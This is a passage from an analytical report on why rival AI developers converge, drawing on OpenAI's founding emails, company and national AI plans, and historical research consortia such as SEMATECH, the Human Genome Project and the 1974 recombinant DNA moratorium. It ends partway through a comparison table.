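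Researchers have misjudged neglected methods before, as with deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that the mainstream of the field regarded deep networks as impractical and theoretically inelegant, and so did not expect the change that came in 2012. A minority had kept working on them. Kitcher makes a similar point about continental drift, which a few geologists kept defending in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved it impossible.

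Results best explain the move to deep learning. Fashion could not plausibly have produced a lead as large as AlexNet's, and the method kept improving. But its success doesn't show that today's developers are right to make so many of the same narrower choices, such as which abilities to train first or which design to scale up. Rewards for imitation and shared benchmarks explain those choices at least as well as results do.

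Which approach works better depends on what people measure. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is nearly 90 times smaller than xAI's Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. A developer that cares about cost might prefer a small model trained this way, while one that wants the highest possible score might apply the same data methods to a larger model. OLMo and Grok 4 are the same broad kind of system, so the comparison cannot show whether a very different kind would do better.

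### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most direct test would be to give each method the same money and engineering help, and measure how much it improves each time its computing power doubles. Deep learning has had years of investment in chips, software and data, so a comparison of today's scores mixes the quality of the method with the size of its head start. As in Arthur's example of lock-in, a method can be behind now and still improve faster. A small trial could detect faster improvement long before one method overtook the other, although the faster improvement might not continue.

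The order of events would also help show why developers converge. If they adopt a method after their own experiments show that it is better, performance probably explains the convergence. If they reassign staff within days of a rival's launch, before they could have tested anything, they are more likely to be following the rival. Each company's records of rejected ideas would be even more informative. Ideas that five laboratories tested and dropped are poor candidates for more money, but a joint fund may be right to support those that all five ignored because they would not improve next quarter's product.

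Comparing the models' mistakes would show how alike they have become, which similar average scores cannot do. Two models might each answer 80% of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 4% of the questions, and they would choose the same wrong option on little more than 1%. If they chose the same wrong option on 10%, they would almost certainly have something in common, such as training text, or one might have learned from the other's outputs. This would not show whether their developers had chosen the best method or copied each other. Either way, shared mistakes would matter for safety, because they would make Naam's hope that rival AIs can check one another much weaker.

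## Do AI developers follow deliberate plans?

Rival laboratories can do similar work because they copy each other, because one method works best, or because each planned to. AI companies publish goals with target dates, and governments publish strategies. Some of these plans have guided spending for years, while others changed as soon as they became expensive.

### A test for a plan

Once something has worked, a company can easily describe it as the plan all along. Four questions help to separate plans from stories that people tell afterwards:

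- Did the developer state the plan before acting on it?
- Did it commit money, staff or computing power?
- Did it keep to the plan when that was costly?
- Did the outcome match?

The question about cost is the most informative, because a company that promises better coding tools and delivers them may only be selling what customers want, which a determinist would expect even without the promise. The question about outcomes is about whether planning works, which is a separate issue because a company can follow a plan faithfully and still fail.

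Having the same goal is also different from having a joint plan. Suppose three drug companies want a vaccine against the same disease. If each runs its own trials on its own schedule, they have parallel plans. They have a joint plan only if they agree, say, that one will develop a vaccine for children and another a vaccine for the elderly.

### What OpenAI's founders intended

The best view of a developer's private plans comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015. He accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run it, of betraying its charitable purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026), so the court never ruled on the accusation. By then, years of private emails had become public. Each side had reason to release the ones that helped it, so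 they are not a fair sample, but they are still valuable because the writers were explaining their plans before anyone knew how things would turn out.

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message from Altman to Musk in May 2015. Altman thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Fear of a rival was therefore part of the plan from the start. In February 2016 Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

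OpenAI later stopped publishing much of its research, and critics accused it of abandoning its principles. Emails between its founders suggest that they expected this. In his December 2015 draft of the launch announcement, Altman wrote of spreading AI technology as broadly as possible. Three weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk and the others that it would make sense to "start being less open" as they got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Sutskever thought that sharing everything was right for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

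In July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman something much closer to a research plan, which OpenAI (2024) published during the dispute. The company would produce the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware. He also made forecasts, which can now be checked against events:

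| Forecast in July 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" within three years | OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem within three years | An OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions within three years | An OpenAI system solved every problem at a world final in 2025 |
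| Convincing chatbots within three years | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Less than $10 billion of hardware is enough for AGI | Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months |

Sutskever was right about much of what AI would do, but he expected it years too early and at a small fraction of the cost. He was also wrong about the method. In 2017 he called self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, a key path to AGI, but language models later became OpenAI's main business. In January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path, and when Altman updated Musk that December, he began with a video game and robot hands before mentioning fast progress on language.

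The belief in computing power lasted. Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017. It argued that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, such as computing power, data, training time and a goal that the system can keep improving at. In early 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel that he still believed this (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), though in 2019 he had put the odds that it was right at about even. OpenAI said early on that it was betting on scale, spent money on it and was largely right, but it changed what it scaled in response to results.

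OpenAI's legal structure changed too. In July 2017 Musk forwarded a news report about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and said it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied the same day with a three-stage plan. OpenAI would be a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit company for AI research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, with question marks for the date. Talks about the second stage broke down that September because Musk wanted control. His co-founders told him they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk left in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, with the nonprofit still in charge, but the government project never happened.

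Brockman also wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. The Next Web reports that he called his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie" in his private journal, and that the judge thought the entries suggested an intention to deceive. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* replies that Musk quoted the journal without its context and had himself agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017. In its countersuit, OpenAI (2025) maintained that its one mission since 2015 has been to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. Even if so, that mission is broad enough to be compatible with almost any structure.

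WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026) concludes from the trial testimony that the cost of computing power narrowed OpenAI's options, though people still dispute how much the founders also wanted profit. Either way, they gave up the idea of working without investors when it became expensive. Personal relations also mattered. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times that the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on a few powerful people "and their personal rivalries" (*OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

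### An automated researcher by 2028

OpenAI's most specific current plan is to automate its own research. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), he called these goals the core thrust of the company's research programme.

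OpenAI declared its first goal, an AI research intern, met on 6 September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled person several days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so it is easier to meet than it sounds. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that agents, meaning AI systems that work through a task by themselves, completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. A system that completes about a third of these longer tasks would be useful, but someone would have to check all its work.

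OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers gave them only these two kinds of job and raised the share of monitoring jobs from 10% to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

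OpenAI has clearly committed resources to AI agents. The median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Those figures use customer prices, so the company's own cost is lower. People still make most of the plans. Pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

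OpenAI had promised to slow down or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough, and events in the summer tested that promise. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. On 7 August it found signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted it to more secure computers. In the following week the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but other models took up about 85% of what this freed. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI therefore slowed work on its best model but hardly reduced its research overall, and it expects computing power to move to other uses whenever a new restriction comes in.

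### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei's "race to the top" is his plan for influencing rivals by example, partly through recruitment. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can supervise the industry better if one company explains the risks in detail. Amodei thinks the strategy works to some extent even for a company that isn't ahead.

Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the whole field, and Anthropic has resolved that tension differently over time. In 2023 it explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun offering it to customers only when it was closer to what others already sold. By 2026 its models were at the top of the rankings. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders can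 confirm a few cases, such as the recent delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, but not the general claim.

There is some evidence that rivals followed Anthropic's example. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But the British government had asked companies for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised them at another summit in Seoul, so governments may deserve much of the credit. These policies also take fairly little effort to write. If a rival copied something more burdensome, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research, that would be much better evidence that setting an example works.

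The company's plans for regulation have changed quickly. In 2025 it supported laws requiring openness about safety, reasoning that lawmakers should wait for clearer evidence before writing binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this evidence had arrived, and he proposed compulsory testing modelled on aircraft regulation. He warned that demanding much more would get ahead of the dangers. By November he wanted a speed limit on AI self-improvement and a government power to block training runs. He had said in June that stricter measures might become necessary, so the plan was conditional and its timing depended on events.

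### Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek

DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Its work on the game of Go and on protein structures fits that aim, but the aim is so broad that almost any project would. Google's shift to large language models looks more like a response to a rival. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and Sutskever estimated that year that Google Brain, the company's AI laboratory alongside DeepMind, had about 100,000 graphics chips, more than 150 times as many as OpenAI. But OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and within months Google launched a competitor and merged its two laboratories. In February 2026 its parent company expected to spend at least $175 billion on data centres and other equipment that year. Google has clearly chosen to compete at the frontier, but it made much of that choice after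 OpenAI showed what customers wanted.

Meta's record is easier to judge because it made a specific promise. In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that Meta would own 350,000 of Nvidia's best chips by the end of the year, and that it would build general intelligence and make it openly available. That July he published a long argument for open models. Meta's next big release disappointed users in April 2025, and he responded by setting up a new laboratory and investing $14 billion in the company of the man he chose to lead it. He then wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Its Muse Spark model, which brought the company back among the leaders in April 2026, was closed. Meta kept its goal and increased its spending, but dropped the commitment to openness that had set it apart from its rivals.

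DeepSeek has been more consistent. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it from his hedge fund. In a 2024 interview, he said that it was aiming for AGI and would keep its models open, and that it was betting on mathematics and code, models that handle images as well as text, and language. He called mathematics and code a natural testing ground for AGI because a computer can check the answers. Six months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained largely on such problems, and it still published the weights of its best model in April 2026. OpenAI had shown the value of reasoning models a few months before R1, so R1 was partly imitation. A company also has less to lose from openness when it doesn't depend on selling access to its models.

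### National plans

Under its 2017 AI plan, China aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The government's targets for the size of the core AI industry were 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. By official counts the industry passed the 2025 target several years early, though officials decide which companies to count.

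The plan was much less successful at picking the companies and methods that would matter. In late 2017 the government chose Baidu to lead on self-driving cars, Alibaba on managing cities, Tencent on medical images and iFlytek on speech. Alibaba and Tencent are now among China's leading developers of language models, though the government hadn't chosen them for that. Other leading developers, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, didn't exist in 2017. Polanyi would have expected this, since nobody at the time knew enough to pick language models. But public money for research, training and data centres helped whichever method won, so a government can make a country strong in AI without foreseeing which methods will succeed.

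China's *AI Plus* policy of August 2025 mainly promotes the use of AI, aiming for 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Beijing's chip policy is the clearest sign that it will make sacrifices to carry out a plan. The government told companies to hold off buying one of Nvidia's best products, accepting slower AI research in the short run to protect domestic chipmakers.

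The American government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations on faster innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. The plan set no date for reaching any level of AI, and private companies own most of the computing power it depends on. It called for denying rivals access to advanced chips, but in December President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The plan also called for leading American open models, but nearly a year after its publication, the highest-scoring open-weight models on Epoch AI's index were Chinese.

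The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is much more like a plan. The order required the Department of Energy to connect government supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, choose at least 20 scientific challenges within 60 days and show the platform working on one of them within 270 days. The mission's broader aim is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others signed agreements to take part, so rivals are contributing to a single public project. But the mission's purpose is to apply AI to physics, energy and other sciences, and each company still decides how to build its next model.

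### General intelligence as a shared goal

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek all say that they are working towards AGI, and Amodei describes something similar as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A shared goal like this could lead rivals, without any agreement, to buy the same chips, hire the same people and value the same kinds of progress.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the agreement is an illusion. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while others mean something closer to the general abilities of a human mind, so a company could reach the first without the second. They also argue that such definitions hide choices about values, since counting only paid work assumes that what people pay for is what matters, and that researchers may adopt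 a goal because of luck or money rather than its merits, much as Hooker described for hardware. They recommend pursuing several specific goals, using a variety of approaches, and including a wider range of people in choosing the goals.

Defenders of AGI as a goal reply that it doesn't need a precise definition to be useful. It can also be made more precise. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, so that people could measure progress even if they disagreed about the name. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit this proposal with facing the disagreement openly. If the field must have a unifying goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is even vaguer than AGI. Their case for many specific goals is stronger than their case against AGI.

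Both sides may overestimate how much a developer's goal determines its research. OpenAI pursued AGI through video games and robot hands before it turned to language, so the same goal led to very different research. Amodei told Patel that AI had advanced at about the pace he expected, but that he doubted he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". Programming became a priority across the industry because customers paid for it and computers can check the results. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to around $10 billion in 2025, and programming tools were a large part of its sales.

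The goal probably affects pace more than direction. In 2015 Altman wanted to build AGI first because he thought somebody would build it anyway. In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who believe that whoever is first wins everything have a reason to hurry, even if they disagree about what to build.

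### No plan for alignment, and no joint plan

Developers have repeatedly expected to solve safety on a schedule. In January 2018 Brockman thought OpenAI was on course to do so, at least in broad strokes, within three years. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. People familiar with the work told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power. The plan was clearly stated in advance, with a deadline and a set share of computing power, but it failed as soon as it competed with other uses for the same chips.

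By September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He was supporting a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. He published this on the same weekend that OpenAI reported its progress towards an automated researcher (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

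These judgements come from people whose job is to worry about the problem, but who would also know if a plan existed. Their employers do have research agendas, and OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. Much of that growth followed the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI was reacting to events more than following a schedule. OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and that publishing its measurements doesn't mean it intends to go that far. It has set a date for the automated researcher but not for the methods that would keep that system's successors under control.

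The emails and public records show several parallel plans and one loosely shared goal, but no joint plan that divides the work among rivals. Most of the plans concern inputs: more chips, larger models and, lately, AI that does the research. The closest things to a joint plan are the safety accord that companies signed at the White House in September and a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, but both concern how developers behave rather than which problems each will work on. Companies could have a private understanding that nobody has leaked, but the founders' emails give little reason to suspect one. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone on the team, and asked whether he could raise their pay.

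## What earlier coordinated research programmes achieved

AI developers have no joint plan today, but in the 1980s the Japanese and American governments each tried to plan a large part of AI research. Chipmakers, geneticists and biologists have also coordinated their work, sometimes with direct rivals. In each case, the hardest thing to know is what would have happened without the coordination.

### Two plans for thinking machines

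Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. A central institute ran it with engineers from Japan's computer manufacturers. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost over ten years at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The project committed to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If all whales are mammals and all mammals breathe air, it can conclude that whales breathe air. Useful reasoning needs huge numbers of such steps, so the engineers designed special computers with many processors working at once.

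Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems (FGCS) project built working machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could guide the design of hardware and software together, and for its enormous gains from parallel processing. Tick (1992), who evaluated the project in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, mentions spending a year at its institute on a visitor's grant. Both were judging the engineering, and few people outside the project ever used the machines. A follow-on project, which KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* dates to April 1993, moved the software to ordinary computers.

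Ordinary computers had improved too quickly for special machines to keep their advantage. If a special machine starts out five times as fast as an ordinary one, and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, its advantage is gone in three and a half years. AI then moved away from hand-written rules and towards systems that learn from data. Without the project, Japan would probably have had fewer experts in parallel computing, but it is hard to see how the direction of AI would have been different.

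Fear of the Japanese project helped win support for an American one. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes the plan as a pyramid, with chip-making services at the bottom, then better chips, new computer designs and AI software, and at the top machines that could see, hear, speak and think. DARPA meant to advance every level together, so that each would be ready when the next one needed it. According to *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA also planned an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, programs to help the Navy run a battle, and self-driving vehicles for the Army.

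Roland and Shiman conclude that "the connection failed". The programme never connected its levels and never produced machine intelligence. By November 1989 the office that ran it had its third director since 1986. The second had cut the money for AI, and the third restored it. Meanwhile the chief scientist had become absorbed in building a computer that could do a trillion operations a second, and its uses had become secondary.

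Some parts of the programme were useful. In 1990 the American military used one of its planning tools to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. By late 1989 a speech system could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy. The manager of the speech research also commissioned a standard library of recordings, and the teams he funded met every year to test their systems on the same samples. Koch and Peterson trace the practice of competing on benchmarks in AI to American government funders, so the programme may have influenced the field more through its tests than through its plan.

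Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web in the same years with almost no financial support, and wonders what would have happened if DARPA had backed networking instead of AI. The promise of networking is much easier to see now than it was in 1983. *ARPA and SCI*, another historical review, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature. Levin and Maas agree, and think DARPA misjudged how well anyone understood the problem. The budget was also small. At about $100 million a year, it was less than a hundredth of what the United States would have spent on AI in the 1980s at Apollo's peak share of national income.

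DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, withdrew its support before they finished, and never gave them full access to its files. Their account is therefore incomplete, but they had little reason to flatter the agency.

The two governments were rivals, yet both invested in parallel computers and in reasoning from rules that people had written. Their plans were more alike than one might expect because the planners had read much the same research.

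### Chipmakers that shared their research

Fourteen American chipmakers that were losing sales to Japanese companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987. The Defense Department paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could leave after giving two years' notice. More than half of the 400 technical staff were on loan from the members for six months to two and a half years.

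SEMATECH worked on how to make chips but could not design or sell them, and its members went on competing over everything else. One of its first goals was to narrow circuit lines from 0.80 to 0.25 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) so that more circuits would fit on a chip.

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examines how Sematech affected its members' own research. If companies joined to commit each other to research that helps everyone but that none would pay for alone, their total research spending should have risen, by up to $100 million a year. If they joined to stop repeating each other's work, it should have fallen.

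Irwin and Klenow compared members of SEMATECH, the US semiconductor research consortium, with non-members among 71 companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's past spending, its age and the state of the industry. Members spent less on research than they otherwise would have, by about 1.4% of sales. On sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, that is about $300 million, which reduced research spending by members in the sample from $2.5 billion to $2.2 billion. Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH mostly removed duplicated research. They also thought this weakened the case for public money, since companies that save by sharing research have a reason to do it without a subsidy.

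The $300 million estimate should be treated as a rough guess. When Flamm and Wang reran the same data in *SEMATECH Revisited*, they got a reduction of 0.01% of sales where the published figure was 1.04%. They did reproduce another published reduction, 1.53%, which gave large companies more weight. Twelve of the 71 companies in the sample did not make chips. After correcting the sample and extending it to 1998, Flamm and Wang still thought that members had probably cut their research somewhat, but the margins of error were wide.

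They also showed that sharing can increase research. Suppose two companies must each spend 30 on the same early steps and then 50 on a product of their own that will earn 70. Working separately, each would spend 80 to earn 70, so neither would start. If they split the cost of the early steps, each would spend 65 and both would go ahead. Avoiding duplication alone raises total research spending from zero to 130.

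The stronger evidence that SEMATECH helped its members is that they kept funding it after federal money ended in 1996, and paid more than before. The recovery of American chipmakers in the years after it began is weak evidence, because the dollar also fell, the United States made a trade agreement with Japan, and the market moved from memory chips, where Japan was strong, towards microprocessors.

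SEMATECH's shared research moved towards areas where its member chipmakers competed least. In 1989 it spent less than $30 million on projects with the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Two years later it spent about $130 million of its $233 million budget on such projects. All the members bought from these suppliers, so better machines helped everyone without putting one member ahead. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had abandoned its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips. AI developers who pool their research can expect a similar shift towards tools and tests that they all use.

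### A timetable for a whole industry

The American chip industry also wrote roadmaps, the first in 1992. They became international at the end of the decade, and the last edition was dated 2015. Each one covered about the next 15 years, gave the year chips should reach each size, and marked the steps nobody yet knew how to take.

A common timetable is useful because no company can move to smaller circuits alone. A new chip-printing machine is of no use until other suppliers have the right chemicals and inspection tools ready. The roadmap set a target year for hundreds of companies and university groups, and each decided for itself how to meet it. This resembles Polanyi's analogy of people solving a jigsaw puzzle together, each able to see the pieces the others have placed.

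The semiconductor industry's roadmap also seems to have sped up chip development. The 1994 edition projected circuit lines of 0.18 microns for 2001, but the 1997 edition moved the date up to 1999. Companies could see from the published dates what their rivals were aiming for, so they had to arrive early to gain an advantage. The industry went from releasing a new generation of chips about every three years to about every two. If each generation doubles the number of transistors in the same area, that number grows 16-fold over 12 years at the slower pace and 64-fold at the faster one.

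Chips had been improving for decades before anyone wrote a roadmap and would have kept improving without one. In 1992 SEMATECH had adopted the goal of shortening the time between generations, and competition was fierce, so the roadmaps explain only part of the speed-up. They probably had more influence on the direction of chip development. Suppliers who prepared for the next reduction in size had less reason to work on different kinds of chip, which is how a technology gets locked in.

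A shared AI agenda could speed up development even if its supporters want to slow it down. If developers published common targets for capabilities, each would know exactly what it had to beat. Common targets for safety tests would create the same pressure to compete, but on safety, which would be more useful.

### When consortia worked in Japan

A single consortium can succeed for many reasons, but Japan set up enough of them to allow comparison. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared about 145 that began between 1980 and 1992 with government support. They counted members' patents in the technologies each consortium worked on, before and after it started, and compared these with the patents of similar companies that had not joined.

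Consortium members did better, but only by about 5% in the strictest comparison, which used American patents. Their advantage grew around the time a typical consortium ended. Many consortia owned the patents that came out of the joint work, and Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies saved their best findings until they could patent them alone. Members of any AI agreement to pool discoveries would be tempted to do the same.

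Some consortia did much better than others. The researchers estimated that a consortium whose members were more alike in technology than usual (by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread) produced about 14% more patents per member. Companies with similar technology can use each other's findings. A consortium whose members competed more than usual in the same product markets produced about 8% fewer, though this effect could not be distinguished from chance in the strictest test. Consortia that did basic research also did better than those working on products. Budget size made little difference, although the researchers could measure it only roughly.

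*Japanese Research Consortia* (1997) found that companies that often took part in consortia spent more on research, whereas Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH's members spent less. Both findings could be right, because sharing research reduces spending when companies had been duplicating each other's work and increases it when it makes new projects worthwhile.

The leading AI developers use very similar technology, which should help them use shared results, but they also sell nearly the same products, which should make them reluctant to share. Judging by the Japanese evidence, a consortium for basic safety research has better prospects than one for building models.

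### The genome project and its rival

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all of human DNA by 2005. By Levin and Maas's figures, it cost the equivalent of about $5 billion, or $400 million a year over 13 years. Governments and a British charity paid laboratories in several countries, which divided the genome among themselves. In 1996 the heads of the largest laboratories agreed to put every sequence on an open website within 24 hours, so a laboratory could not keep data to itself by sequencing it first.

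In May 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the human genome in three years. The public Human Genome Project, which had been aiming for a nearly perfect sequence, then moved its finish date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft before that. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at its draft, and the public project finished in April 2003, two years ahead of its original date.

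Competition from the company Celera probably explains part of why the Human Genome Project finished two years early. Sequencing machines were also improving quickly, so the project might well have finished early without a rival. Its decision to produce a rough draft of the whole genome before a finished version looks more clearly like a response to Celera. Celera also benefited from the public project, because it used the openly published data in its own draft.

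For two years Celera held rights over the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data freely for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this episode to measure how such rights affect later research.

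Williams studied 27,882 genes, of which 1,682 were Celera genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene and 2.1 on each of the other genes that became known in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of those other genes.

Celera's rights do not fully explain these gaps, because the public project had targeted medically important genes early, leaving the company with less promising ones. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes with each other. The public project resequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and nothing known about the genes beforehand predicted which would come first. Research on each group increased when its genes became free. At the end of the decade, scientists' knowledge of the group that waited an extra year was still about a year behind. Across all the tests,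 Celera's rights reduced later research and products by 20% to 30%.

Williams did not measure whether Celera's entry was good overall. If the company brought the whole genome forward by a year or two, that could outweigh the harm to research on 6% of the genes. The study does show that a temporary restriction can have lasting effects even when everyone knows when it will end. AI developers now keep most of their methods private. If AI research works in a similar way, keeping methods secret for a year or two could hold back outside researchers, including those who work on safety, for longer than that. It would also hold back rivals' work on capabilities, which people who want a slower pace might welcome.

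### Seven months without some experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off from experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and from experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

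As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied with the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made rules of this kind a condition of its grants. It began to relax them within three years, as the feared dangers did not appear.

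The 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months and did little harm beyond the delay. It probably did not prevent a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared, but nobody knew this in 1974, so the halt was not a mistake. Without it, some laboratories would have gone ahead a year or two earlier, and politicians might have written the rules instead of scientists.

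Several circumstances helped the pause. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of them depended on public funders who could withdraw their money. The letter described the forbidden experiments precisely, and biologists had plenty of other work to do while they waited. There was also little money to be made from the technique yet.

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Genentech, the first company built on the method, started in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to make insulin in bacteria. In 1977 researchers at the University of California in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with permitted carrier DNA. Genentech and its partners built the human insulin gene from chemicals, partly because the rules covered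 natural human DNA more strictly, and succeeded in 1978. The rules changed the direction of research as well as its pace, and commercial rivalry began to test them within about a year.

### What the successes have in common

Four conditions recur in these cases: a target that people could describe in advance, shared costs, a small number of members, and little reward for being first.

| Programme | Clear target? | Who bore the cost | Who took part | Reward for being first |
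|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | No | Government | One institute | Little within the project |
| Strategic Computing | No | Government | One agency and its contractors | Little within the programme |
| SEMATECH | Yes | Members and government | 14 companies, later 11 | Little in the shared research, large outside it |
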